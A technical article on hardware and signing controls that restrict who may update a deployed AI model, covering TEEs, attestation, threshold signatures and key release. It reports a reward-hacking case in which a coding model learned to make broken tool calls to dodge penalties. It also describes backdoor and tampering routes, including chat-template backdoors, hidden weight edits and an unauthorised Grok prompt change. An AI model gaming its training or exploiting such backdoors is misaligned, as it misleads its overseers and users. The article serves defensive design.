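# Hardware controls on updating deployed machine-learning models

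## Deployed models, trusted execution environments and attestation

Hardware controls on model updates are features of processors and security chips that restrict who can change a deployed machine-learning model and when a change can take effect. Owners often update such models by retraining them and replacing their weights (the numbers, set by training, that largely determine a model's answers), loading an adapter (a small file of extra weights), or rewriting the surrounding software and standing instructions. Anyone who can make these changes without permission can control how the model behaves for all its users. Chip makers built most of the relevant hardware to keep data secret on rented computers, and how well it also prevents tampering varies by product.

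A deployed model is a trained model in service, together with everything else, apart from the user's request, that determines how it answers. The inference server is the software that loads the model and uses it to answer requests. The accelerator is the graphics processor (GPU) or similar chip that holds the model's weights in its memory and does the arithmetic. An update is any lasting change to the deployed model. Replacing a file is an update, and so is writing a few bytes into the accelerator's memory, even if no file changes.

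### One update with no hardware protection

Suppose a company has retrained its customer-service model and rents machines from a cloud provider to run it. A job on the training cluster writes the new weights to a set of files, which can total 100 gigabytes or more for a large model. The company copies the files to cloud storage. The inference server reads them into its main memory, then sends them across the PCIe bus (the link between the central processor and its plug-in devices) into the accelerator's memory. Users get their answers from that last copy, so if someone has altered it, having intact files in storage does not protect them.

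The people to worry about at the training cluster are mostly insiders. In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) count executives among them, because a senior manager can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne also regard poisoned training data as the main route to a corrupted model. Checking the files later will not catch this, because the poisoned weights are the ones the company meant to ship.

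The obvious attack on a stored model is to replace it with a poisoned version trained elsewhere. An outsider with stolen credentials or a member of the cloud provider's staff could do this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper mainly about secrecy, describes an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account, edits one access policy and decrypts the stored weights. This attacker steals the weights, but an account with such powers can usually overwrite them as well.

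The inference server takes input from strangers. An attacker who finds a bug that lets them run code on the server can write to any memory the server can write to, including the weights. The cloud operator doesn't need a bug, because its hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones, can ordinarily read and write the memory of every virtual machine it runs.

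The accelerator is no safer by default. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's H100 chip, note that in its normal mode an administrator of the host machine can freely read and modify the chip's control registers and memory. *CloakLM* (2026) also treats other customers' virtual machines, neighbouring GPUs and anyone tapping the bus as threats. However, it covers only theft, and a passive tap on the bus can't change anything.

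The attacker may be an outsider, the cloud operator, an insider at the company that owns the model, or a server that one of them has already taken over. Banerjee and Aarne classify attackers by motive. They think nation-states are the most likely attackers, and they also include terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents. They leave out ordinary criminals because tampering earns so little compared with theft or ransom. They give direct edits to the weights a low priority because these are easy to notice. Zeroed weights are visible, and random noise makes a model measurably worse than its logged checkpoints. That reasoning seems right for crude damage to a file that somebody tests again. It is less convincing for a copy in accelerator memory, which may never go through those tests, and it does not cover swaps, which do worry them.

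### Reading the weights and changing them

Confidentiality means that nobody can read the weights without permission, and integrity means that nobody can change them without permission. A hospital that runs a freely downloadable model doesn't need to keep the weights secret, but it very much needs to know that its copy is the one it tested. Conversely, an employee with access to the update system could ruin a model whose weights no outsider has ever seen.

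Encrypting memory can keep it confidential without protecting its integrity, as AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) shows. SEV, which appeared in AMD's server processors in 2017, encrypts the memory of each virtual machine with a key that the hypervisor never gets. The hypervisor cannot read the memory, but it can still corrupt it by writing to it, or save a page of encrypted data and put it back later, so that the virtual machine decrypts the old contents as if they were current. An attacker could use this method to replace a model's new weights with old ones without having read either version. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) lists plain SEV as protecting confidentiality only. A successor, SEV-ES, also hid the processor's registers but remained open to attacks on memory integrity, according to Red Hat's *Configuring RHEL on Public Cloud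 Platforms with AMD SEV SNP*.

AMD closed the gap in 2021 with SEV-SNP, which relies on access control more than cryptography for the fix. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* explains it for general readers. The processor keeps a table with a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory, and the entry records who may write to that page. Only special processor instructions and similar trusted means can edit the table directly. Once a page belongs to a virtual machine, a hypervisor that tries to write there triggers a fault. The entry also fixes the address at which the virtual machine should see the page, so the hypervisor can't rearrange pages.

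Most published work on trusted hardware for AI is about preventing model theft. Even *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general internet document on attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives as its machine-learning example a manufacturer who wants to hide a model from its own customers. Banerjee and Aarne complain that there are frameworks for keeping weights secret but no equivalent for integrity. A design from this literature may well prevent tampering too, but each one needs to be checked.

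### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing a single weight in a model file gives a completely different hash, and finding another file with the same hash should be infeasible. When software or hardware takes such a hash of code or data before using it, engineers call the result a measurement.

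A hash helps only if the person checking it has the correct value to compare it with, and an attacker who can replace a file can often replace a hash stored beside it. Digital signatures address this problem. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints as the defence against swapped models. Signing protects a file only against change and does not stop anyone from reading it.

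An attacker may have altered the software that checks the signature. The usual defence is for each layer of the system to measure the next one before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system kernel. The chain begins with the root of trust, the hardware component and key on which all later checks rely and which nothing else verifies. Manufacturers try to make that component impossible to modify, for instance by burning a key into the chip at the factory.

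None of this protects a model between the time it is checked and the time it is used. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) notes that current systems hash the weights on the central processor and then copy them to the accelerator. An attacker with access to the bus or to accelerator memory can alter the weights after the check. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, propose hashing the weights on the accelerator itself, where the computation also happens. They have built the hashing, but the hardware guarantee that nobody has tampered with the check depended on an Intel feature, TDX Connect, that they still described as upcoming in October 2025.

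### What a trusted execution environment isolates

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose memory and code the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. Normally, more privileged software can access everything that runs with less privilege. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian et al., 2025) surveys processor-based TEEs, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by how much code and memory each one protects.

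Arm's TrustZone, introduced in 2004, splits a chip into a normal world and a secure world, each with its own operating system. Phones use it to protect sensitive operations and data, as in Samsung's Knox. Each chip has only one secure world, with a fixed operating system, so TrustZone suits a few small security programs from the phone's maker far better than programs from many cloud customers who distrust one another. Its protected memory is typically tens of megabytes, too little for a large model.

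Intel's SGX, released in 2015, protects chosen memory inside a single process, in an area called an enclave. The operating system still runs the process but can't look inside the enclave. The first version offered about 128 megabytes for all enclaves combined, and later server chips raised the limit to hundreds of gigabytes. Developers must decide what goes inside the enclave and adapt their programs. In return, they get a small trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

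Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA each isolate an entire virtual machine. The hypervisor still controls when the machine runs and how much memory it gets, but cannot read or change the machine's contents. Applications run unmodified, which is a large part of why this design dominates in the cloud. TDX and SEV-SNP are in commercial use there, while CCA had not reached production clouds as of early 2026, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026).

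TEEs require trusting a great deal of code. *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) counts 46,000 lines in Intel's TDX module and at least 25 million in the operating system inside the protected machine, and the inference server must be trusted too. This matters more for tampering than the products' marketing suggests, because a TEE blocks access from outside but does not stop an attacker who exploits a bug in the code already inside. Michaud and colleagues place such attacks outside the guarantees of TEEs. Researchers have also found a string of flaws in the isolation itself, in both SEV-SNP and TDX, which require firmware and microcode updates.

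All of these protect the central processor and its memory, but a large model usually runs on an accelerator. NVIDIA's confidential mode, which first appeared on the H100, extends protection to the GPU and is designed to prevent both theft and tampering. It requires a protected virtual machine on the central processor. The GPU and the virtual machine establish session keys and exchange data through a buffer in ordinary memory. The data is encrypted or signed so that the receiving side can detect changes. A firewall on the chip blocks the host from the protected region of GPU memory, which holds the weights and user data.

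NVIDIA publishes so little about the H100's confidential mode that it is hard to judge how completely it protects against the host. Gu and colleagues scanned the 16 megabytes of addresses through which the host reaches the H100's control registers, in steps of four bytes. With confidential mode on, almost everything read as zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public document explains what they all do. They also found that one command channel encrypts commands but leaves some bookkeeping data exposed. A hostile host could modify that data to reorder, repeat or drop commands. This is far less than the ability to rewrite weights at will, but it is still an integrity weakness. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended protecting the bookkeeping data as well.

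*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts traffic to and from the processor but not its own memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts these as well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models across up to eight Blackwell chips with encrypted links between them. Their paper, from the vendor Confidential.ai, measures speed and assumes the security guarantee holds.

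### One attestation from start to finish

A customer cannot see remotely whether the cloud provider has switched on a machine's protection or installed the latest fixes. Attestation addresses this with a hardware-signed statement containing measurements of what the machine loaded. Birkholz and colleagues call the machine the attester, the party that examines its evidence the verifier, and the party that acts on the result the relying party.

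Gu and colleagues traced the attestation process on an H100. As the chip starts, permanent boot code loads and authenticates the first piece of replaceable firmware. The chip then derives an attestation key from measurements of that firmware and a secret fixed in its circuits, which ties the key to both the firmware and the chip. A separate identity key, which NVIDIA burned in during manufacture, signs a certificate for the attestation key.

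Next, a verifier program inside the protected virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates leading from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier replaces the root certificate supplied by the GPU's driver with its own stored copy, because an attacker may have tampered with the driver. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. After these checks, it fetches the attestation report, which contains 64 measurement records and is signed with the attestation key.

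Finally, the verifier checks the signature, reads which driver and firmware versions the GPU is using, and downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of the measurements those versions should produce. It then compares the GPU's measurements with those lists. The GPU passes only if every measurement matches, and the user can then let it start work.

Someone outside still has to check the virtual machine that runs the verifier, using an attestation from the processor. On an AMD chip, a separate built-in microcontroller hashes the virtual machine's initial code and data, then signs a report containing the hash and the firmware versions with a key unique to that chip. AMD derives this key partly from the firmware version, so old firmware with a known vulnerability can't sign a report as if it were newer. The virtual machine can also add 512 bits of its own data to the report, typically the hash of a public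 key it has just created. A remote server that accepts the report can use that public key to send secrets that only this virtual machine can read, most often the key that decrypts a disk or a set of weights.

The AMD measurement covers what the virtual machine contained at launch, but the weights commonly arrive afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise building the protected program as a generic loader that can run many models. Such a loader has the same measurement whichever model it loads.

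## What counts as changing a deployed model

Hardware can enforce a rule about updates only if the rule specifies exactly what may not change. For example, the measurement of a generic loader doesn't include the weights, so a designer must decide how to cover them and everything else that affects the model's output.

### The parts of a deployed model

One can write a deployed model as a function that gives the probability of each answer *y* to a request *x*:

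*p*(*y* | *x*; *W*, *A*, *K*, *T*, *P*, *S*, *G*, *C*, *M*)

The letters after the semicolon stand for the parts that stay in place from one request to the next:

- *W*, the base weights
- *A*, any adapters loaded on top of them
- *K*, the tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces that the model works with
- *T*, the chat template, a short program that arranges a conversation into the single text the model reads
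- *P*, the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions
- *S*, the sampling settings, which control how randomly the server picks each next piece of text
- *G*, the safety filters, which block or alter some requests and answers
- *C*, the inference code that runs all of this
- *M*, any stored memory, such as notes that an assistant keeps from earlier conversations

An update is a change to any of these parts that can affect the answer to a later request that doesn't include the change. Chat programs normally resend the whole conversation with each new message, so the conversation is part of the request, *x*. A long chat that gradually shifts the model's tone is therefore not an update, but saving a note for the model to use in a new conversation next week is an update.

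In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues use a similar formula, in which the answer depends on the input and on an internal state that changes with experience. They leave out one-off fine-tuning (further training on a small, specific set of examples) and new releases, because they study systems that adapt by themselves. A hardware control has to cover both, since an attacker may need to change the model only once.

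Hardware can detect that bytes have changed but not how the change will affect the model's behaviour, so in practice a control treats any change to the bytes it covers as an update, even a corrected comment in the inference code. This causes some pointless approvals, but nobody has to predict what a change will do to decide whether it needs approval.

The parts that a control covers are its protected set. If the set contains only *W*, an attacker can change the other eight parts. The set also needs to include any code that can alter or bypass its members, which nearly always means the inference code. vLLM's *Security*, the security guide for a widely used open-source inference server, warns that an add-on can register the same network address as one of the server's core functions and silently replace what that function does. Protecting the weights does little good if the replacement never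 sends requests to them.

Leaving out the chat template is also a serious gap. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the templates of eighteen models. When a user's message contained a chosen phrase, the altered template inserted hidden instructions before the operator's system prompt, and average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, the models performed as well as before, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the change. The attack affects people who download a model file modified and republished by someone else. Automated scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for such files, did not flag the altered files.

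These files were in GGUF, a format that packs the weights and the template together. A hash of the whole file would have changed, but a hash of the weights alone would not have. People who download these files often have no trusted hash to check them against. Fogel and colleagues point out that developers typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers produce most of the compressed files that people run.

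### Five routes and the hash of the base weights

Someone can change a deployed model's behaviour by replacing files on disk, loading an adapter while the server is running, writing to the weights in memory, retraining the model on the machine that serves it, or adding to a stored memory or context. The table shows how each method affects the hash of the base weights, in the file and in the accelerator's memory.

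| Route | Base-weight file | Base weights in accelerator memory |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing files on disk | New hash if the replacement holds base weights; same hash if it holds a template, tokenizer or prompt | Follows the file at the next load |
| Loading an adapter at run time | Same hash | Same hash if the adapter stays separate; new hash if the server merges it into the weights |
| Writing to weights in memory | Same hash | New hash |
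| Retraining on the device | Same hash until a program saves the result over the file | New hash, unless the training changes only an adapter |
| Adding to a stored memory or context | Same hash | Same hash |

A control that hashes the weight file only at loading will therefore miss most of these changes. Hashing the accelerator's memory later would catch direct writes, on-device retraining of the base weights, and merged adapters, but not a separate adapter or a new prompt.

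Deployed models can be changed in several ordinary ways. vLLM can load adapters and accept new weights while it is running, and Apple lets app developers ship models that retrain on the phone. Adding to a model's context counts as an update only if the server keeps the addition for later requests, as it does with a memory file or a longer system prompt.

### Hard cases

The most common kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), is small because it stores the change to a weight matrix as two thin matrices. It leaves the original matrix *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns, unchanged and adds the product *UV*, where *U* has *r* columns and *V* has *r* rows. The adapter therefore stores *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. For a model with 7 billion weights, 32 layers and matrices 4,096 wide, an adapter with *r* = 4 on two matrices per layer takes up about 4 megabytes at two bytes per number,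 compared with 14 gigabytes for the model.

Such a small file can still have wide effects. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a 4-billion-weight model twenty invented facts one after another, training a small adapter for each fact and merging it into the weights before starting the next. When the training data merely repeated each fact, the final model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With varied examples it answered 46% correctly, which is still a large loss. Fine-tuning can also have worse effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work in which training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour made it misbehave much more broadly. It would therefore be a mistake for a control to exempt updates below a certain size.

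An adapter has the same effect whether or not it is merged into the model's weights. For any input vector *h*, (*W* + *UV*)*h* equals *Wh* + *U*(*Vh*), apart from rounding. But only merging changes the hash of the weights in memory. The protected set has to include adapters explicitly, or an attacker can avoid the control by keeping the adapter separate.

A requantised copy is the opposite case, in which every byte may change but the owner wants the behaviour to stay the same. Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer bits, often as a 4-bit code for each weight plus a scale shared by a group of weights. The definition counts a requantised copy as an update, which seems right because the copy is rarely exactly equivalent to the original. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) requantised models after writing new facts into them, changing between 1.1% and 34.6% of the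 codes. Average accuracy on a set of standard tests dropped by only about 0.8 percentage points, but the drop was as large when 1.2% of the codes changed as when 34.6% did. An owner should therefore test and sign each quantised version separately, however few codes have changed.

Liu and colleagues' main result is a harder test of the definition. Many slightly different weights round to the same 4-bit code, so they trained in new knowledge using weight changes small enough to leave the codes the same. Published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models learned 83–99% of a collection of real facts this way. Rounding the weights again with the original scales gave back the released codes, with rare exceptions that they report. The running model had changed, but its official file had not. Liu and colleagues present this as a convenience, since an owner can subtract the new knowledge and return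 to the certified model. They don't claim that the old safety tests still apply to the changed model. The change is plainly an update, and a control that checks only the 4-bit file, or rounds the weights before hashing them, would miss it.

Some experimental models adjust weights while they answer, a technique called test-time training. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) introduces the basic rule with a toy model:

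*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − *η*∇*ℓ*ₜ(*W*ₜ₋₁)

Here *ℓ*ₜ measures how badly the model predicted the *t*-th piece of the text, the gradient ∇*ℓ*ₜ gives the direction in weight space that increases the error fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. After each piece, the weights move a little in the opposite direction. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to existing language models by updating only the last matrix in each feed-forward block.

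Whether weight changes made while a model runs count as an update depends on whether they persist. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), the weights return to their starting values for every new document, so the adjustments are more like a context than an update, even though the hash of the weights in memory changes constantly. The starting weights, the learning rule and the reset code belong in the protected set. If the reset fails, or if one user's adjusted weights are used for another user's request, every request becomes an unapproved update.

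An assistant with lasting memory also meets the definition, because a saved note can change answers weeks later. But the feature would be useless if each note needed approval. A sensible compromise is to protect the code that reads and writes the memory, keep each user's notes out of other users' requests, and leave the contents outside the set. A memory that all users share should be treated more strictly, since one poisoned entry could affect everyone. The damage is at least easy to undo. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern that a model has learned in its weights.

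### Learning after deployment in 2026

General-purpose models deployed in 2026 mostly learn through memory and context. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that memory features are already widely used, while changing weights after deployment is a subject of research. One obstacle to changing weights is the forgetting that O'Neill and colleagues measured. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* also cites a lack of trust, since teams want good answers on poisoning, auditing and rollback before they let a model routinely change itself. Memory has problems too, as Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Learning Bench*, where dedicated memory systems did worse than simply leaving earlier material in the model's context.

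Narrow industrial models are better suited to continual weight updates. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations, a setting where keeping all the old sensor data for retraining is often infeasible. Continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with other methods. The study used recorded data, but commercial products also exist. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announced an MVTec feature that adapts machine-vision models to changing production environments.

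Frequent retraining on a company's own servers is already in use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding tool Cursor collects users' reactions to its Composer model, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. For a hardware control, each release is an ordinary file replacement. These updates can go wrong even without an attacker. Cursor at first threw out training examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. A signature check would not have stopped the updates that taught it this habit, because they would have carried valid signatures.

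### The edit to Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, suddenly began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies on the social network X, including replies to questions about baseball and video games (Newsday, 2025). In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI acknowledged that whoever made the change had got around its review process for prompts.

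xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not edit them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible, release the altered text or explain how the edit got past review, and its account is the only one available. If that account is right, a hash of Grok's weights would have matched the approved value throughout. A control with the prompt in its protected set would at least have forced the edit through an update controller. Whether the controller would have refused depends on who held the right to approve prompts.

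Publishing the prompts turned out to be a weak safeguard. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI quoted a line of the system prompt in its explanation. Willison, a software developer, could not find that line in the history of the published versions, which xAI was copying to the public site by hand. A hardware-signed hash of the prompt in use would have exposed such a mismatch. OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the prompts for their frontier systems secret, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). For companies that do this, a hash would show outsiders only that the prompt had changed.

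The July failure also had a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that an update to upstream code had restored obsolete instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Protecting a prompt file would not have prevented this, because the text that reaches a model often comes from several pieces that code joins together. The control needs to protect that code as well, or hash the finished prompt. xAI described the July change as a faulty update, not an unauthorised one, so a check for permission alone would probably have let it through.

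### How wide to make the protected set

A wider protected set blocks more routes, but it also sends routine work through a slow process. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) cites a finding that 44% of organisations piloting AI models in 2024 relied on frequent updates, often weekly or monthly. Prompts can change even faster, sometimes for good reasons. In July 2025, xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, would search for what Musk or the company had said and align with it. xAI responded by adjusting the prompt (Willison, 2025). If such a fix needed a week of approvals, the bad behaviour would continue in the meantime.

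Base weights, the tokenizer, the chat template and the inference code clearly belong in the protected set, because they affect every user and most operators change them only with a new release. Safety filters belong there too, though operators may need to tighten them quickly. Users can often choose their own sampling settings, so protecting the permitted range is probably enough.

The system prompt is the difficult case. Hashing it takes almost no compute because it is only a few pages of text, but people must spend time approving changes. The Grok case is a good reason to spend that time. Protecting only a core set of instructions and letting staff edit the rest freely would save time, but it is less secure than it appears. Models follow instructions wherever they appear in the prompt, so someone can add a line to the editable part instructing the model to disregard the protected part.

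Weights can also have a small editable region. Wang and colleagues' system, AdaLoc, confines every update to a small block of weights and leaves the others fixed. They designed it to protect against theft by making a stolen copy useless without the block, but it does not prevent unauthorised changes. An owner could use the same layout to protect the model's integrity by permanently locking most of the model and sending only the block through the update controller. Each update would then be much smaller to transfer and check. The block would still need full protection, because AdaLoc picks the weights with the most influence on the model's answers.

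## Who may authorise an update

Once an owner has settled what belongs in the protected set, someone must decide who has to approve changes to it. Companies usually write such rules in terms of people, such as requiring approval from two senior engineers or from the head of safety. A chip can check a digital signature but not a person's job title, so the rule must specify which keys have to sign a change.

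### A single signing key

In the simplest arrangement, the owner creates one signing key and stores the matching public key where an attacker can't replace it, for example in the chip's fuses or in code that the hardware measures at start-up. The update controller, the only component allowed to apply updates, checks each one and refuses any whose signature doesn't match the stored public key.

NVIDIA already signs the models in its NGC catalogue. Each version comes with a signed manifest that lists the hash of every file in the model, which can include the tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights. The signature protects the files against change but not theft, and it shows only that NVIDIA published them. A hospital's decision to put those files into service is separate and needs its own key.

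A valid signature proves that somebody used the private key, but not who used it or whether they understood what they were signing. An attacker who steals the key or deceives its holder can authorise any update, and the hardware will enforce the attacker's choice. If the holder loses the only copy of the key, nobody can update the model. The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, permits a system with a single key but describes it as insecure.

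### Three signatures out of five

The usual remedy is to require valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* keys. If *s*ᵢ is the signature offered for key *i*, and *H*(*u*) is the hash of update *u*, the controller accepts the update when

|{*i* : *s*ᵢ is a valid signature on *H*(*u*) under key *i*}| ≥ *k*

The formula counts keys because a poorly written program that counted signatures could accept three from the same person. The Update Framework forbids repeated signatures from one key for this reason.

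Suppose there are five signers, and an attacker has a 5% chance of gaining control of each one's key over some period. With a single signer, the attacker can approve an update with probability 5%. If the five risks are independent, the probability of controlling at least three keys is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.00116

That is about 0.12%, or 43 times lower. The next table compares other thresholds. Its last column assumes that each signer has an independent 10% chance of being unreachable when an urgent update is ready.

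| Signatures needed | Attacker can approve an update | Owner cannot approve an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Letting any of five people sign alone, which some teams do for convenience, is much worse than having one signer. Requiring all five makes forgery very unlikely but would leave the owner unable to ship an urgent fix two times in five. Requiring three of five is a reasonable compromise. An attacker could still block updates by disabling three signers, and permanently losing three keys would also block them. Keeping an emergency key that works alone, as owners may be tempted to do, brings back the single point of failure.

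The 0.12% figure depends heavily on independence. Five signers may use the same brand of security token, log in through the same identity service or report to the same executive. Let *c* be the probability of an event that gives the attacker all five keys at once. To keep each signer's total risk at 5%, the remaining independent risk has to be *q* = (0.05 − *c*)/(1 − *c*). If *P*₃(*q*) is the three-of-five probability at that risk, the overall probability is

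*c* + (1 − *c*)*P*₃(*q*)

With *c* = 1%, this is 1.06%, about nine times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared event. Requiring all five signatures would not bring it below 1%. If the whole 5% risk is shared, requiring three of five signatures is no safer than requiring one. Past a certain point, an owner gains more from using different token makers and reporting lines than from adding signatures.

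The signers may also share a source of information. If all five copy the hash from one build server, an attacker who controls that server can get all five to sign the wrong file in good faith. For software, a reproducible build solves this problem well, because several parties can compile the same source separately and compare the results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend this for the protected program. Repeating a large training run is expensive and can't be expected to produce identical weights. Signers can often repeat later steps, such as quantisation, to confirm that a compressed copy came from the weights they tested. For the training itself, they have to rely on test results and on records of who handled the files.

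### Different keys for different jobs

A simple threshold treats signers as interchangeable. Three engineers facing the same deadline could approve a release that the safety team has never seen. The Update Framework instead divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys and threshold:

- The root role signs the list of keys that count for every role.
- The targets role signs the names, sizes and hashes of approved files.
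- The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of all the targets lists.
- The timestamp role regularly signs a short statement identifying the latest snapshot, so that a machine can notice when someone is sending it old information.

The snapshot role matters when several teams sign different parts of a deployed model. Without it, an attacker could combine new weights with an old chat template. Each would carry a valid signature, though nobody had tested them together.

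The root keys should stay offline, on devices with no network connection. The timestamp key has to be online because an automatic process uses it, but stealing it does little harm. The Update Framework prohibits online keys for any role that machines ultimately trust to decide which files they may install.

The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. A model owner could let one team sign system prompts but not weights. Uptane, a version of the framework for cars, also describes delegations in which several named roles must all sign the same description of a file. An owner could use this to require signatures from both engineering and safety, so that extra engineering signatures could not substitute for the safety team's.

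Uptane's main addition is a second repository, which lets it use both online and offline keys. According to the Linux Foundation slides *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems made carmakers choose between online keys, which are needed to tailor updates to each car on demand, and offline keys, which are needed to limit the damage from a break-in. In Uptane, people mostly control the image repository, which changes fairly rarely and uses offline keys to sign descriptions of all the available software. An automated director repository uses online keys to choose which software goes to which computer in which car.

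The car's main update computer checks both descriptions before it installs anything. The file sizes and hashes must match, and so must any details the carmaker has marked as essential, such as the hardware type and a release counter. An attacker who takes over the director can therefore choose only from software that people have already signed. This assumes that the attacker does not also control the image repository.

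Model operators may try a release on a few machines first, or send different quantised versions to different accelerators. These choices come up too often for a committee to make each one. With two repositories, an automated service could make them without having the power to introduce a new model.

Both frameworks protect mainly against unauthorised change. The Update Framework does not hide the files, and encryption is optional in Uptane. Neither can stop signers from approving a bad file. Uptane explicitly excludes compromised build systems and malware inside a trusted package, and poisoned weights belong in the same category.

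The list of signers has to change as people come and go. Uptane accepts a new root list only if enough signers on the old list and enough on the new list have signed it. The old signers authorise the handover, and the new ones show that their keys work. If an attacker obtains enough root keys to meet the threshold, The Update Framework advises assuming that the attacker has taken over the affected machines, and recovery has to happen outside the update system. The root role should therefore have the strictest threshold.

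### Releasing a key to an attested machine

Key release means handing over a decryption key only to a machine whose attestation meets a stated policy. It lets the owner's rule cover the machine as well as the files. In the reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025, the owner first encrypts the weights with a data key. A key service then wraps the data key, which means encrypting it with a second key that the service keeps to itself. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage. When a server needs them:

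1. The protected program, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the enclave, opens an encrypted connection to the key service. The messages pass through untrusted software on the host machine.
2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the public key and the measurements of the enclave's code.
3. The enclave sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the service.
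4. The service checks the attestation against its policy. If everything matches, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's fresh public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave uses its private key to recover the data key, and then decrypts the weights.

The host can copy every message but can't decrypt the reply, because the private key never leaves the enclave. This is meant to prevent theft.

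Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service:

| Location | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service, in the model owner's account | Most convenient, and may support attestation rules directly | An attacker who takes over the account or the provider can edit the policy |
| The model owner's own machine | Control of the cloud account no longer gives control of the policy | The owner must build a secure service, check attestations correctly and protect an outside network link |
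| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected hardware | The owner must still build the service, and some enclaves have no lasting storage for the key |

They interpret a RAND report on securing model weights as effectively requiring the third option for models that need the report's two highest levels of protection. Keeping an enclave running permanently, with the key in its encrypted memory, can avoid the storage problem, but an unplanned restart would then be serious because it would erase the key.

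Pattern Labs and Anthropic seem to overstate the second option when they say that it eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, because somebody has to administer the owner's machine too. Whoever can edit the list of approved measurements can add a program that exports the weights, or one that loads any model it receives. That person effectively controls updates, even if the organisation formally gives that authority to someone else.

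NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its guidance on confidential virtual machines, divides responsibility among three parties. The model provider defines the approved software, a key-release authority applies the policy, and the platform operator runs the machines without access to the keys. But the document lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the design does not stop.

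A single administrator who can change the update policy can cancel the benefit of a signature threshold by admitting a program that skips the signature check. Suppose updates need three of five signatures, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each signer and the administrator. The chance of failing to compromise three signers is 0.99884, so the chance of getting in by either route is 1 − (0.99884 × 0.95), or about 5.1%. This is slightly worse than the 5% risk with one signer and no such administrator.

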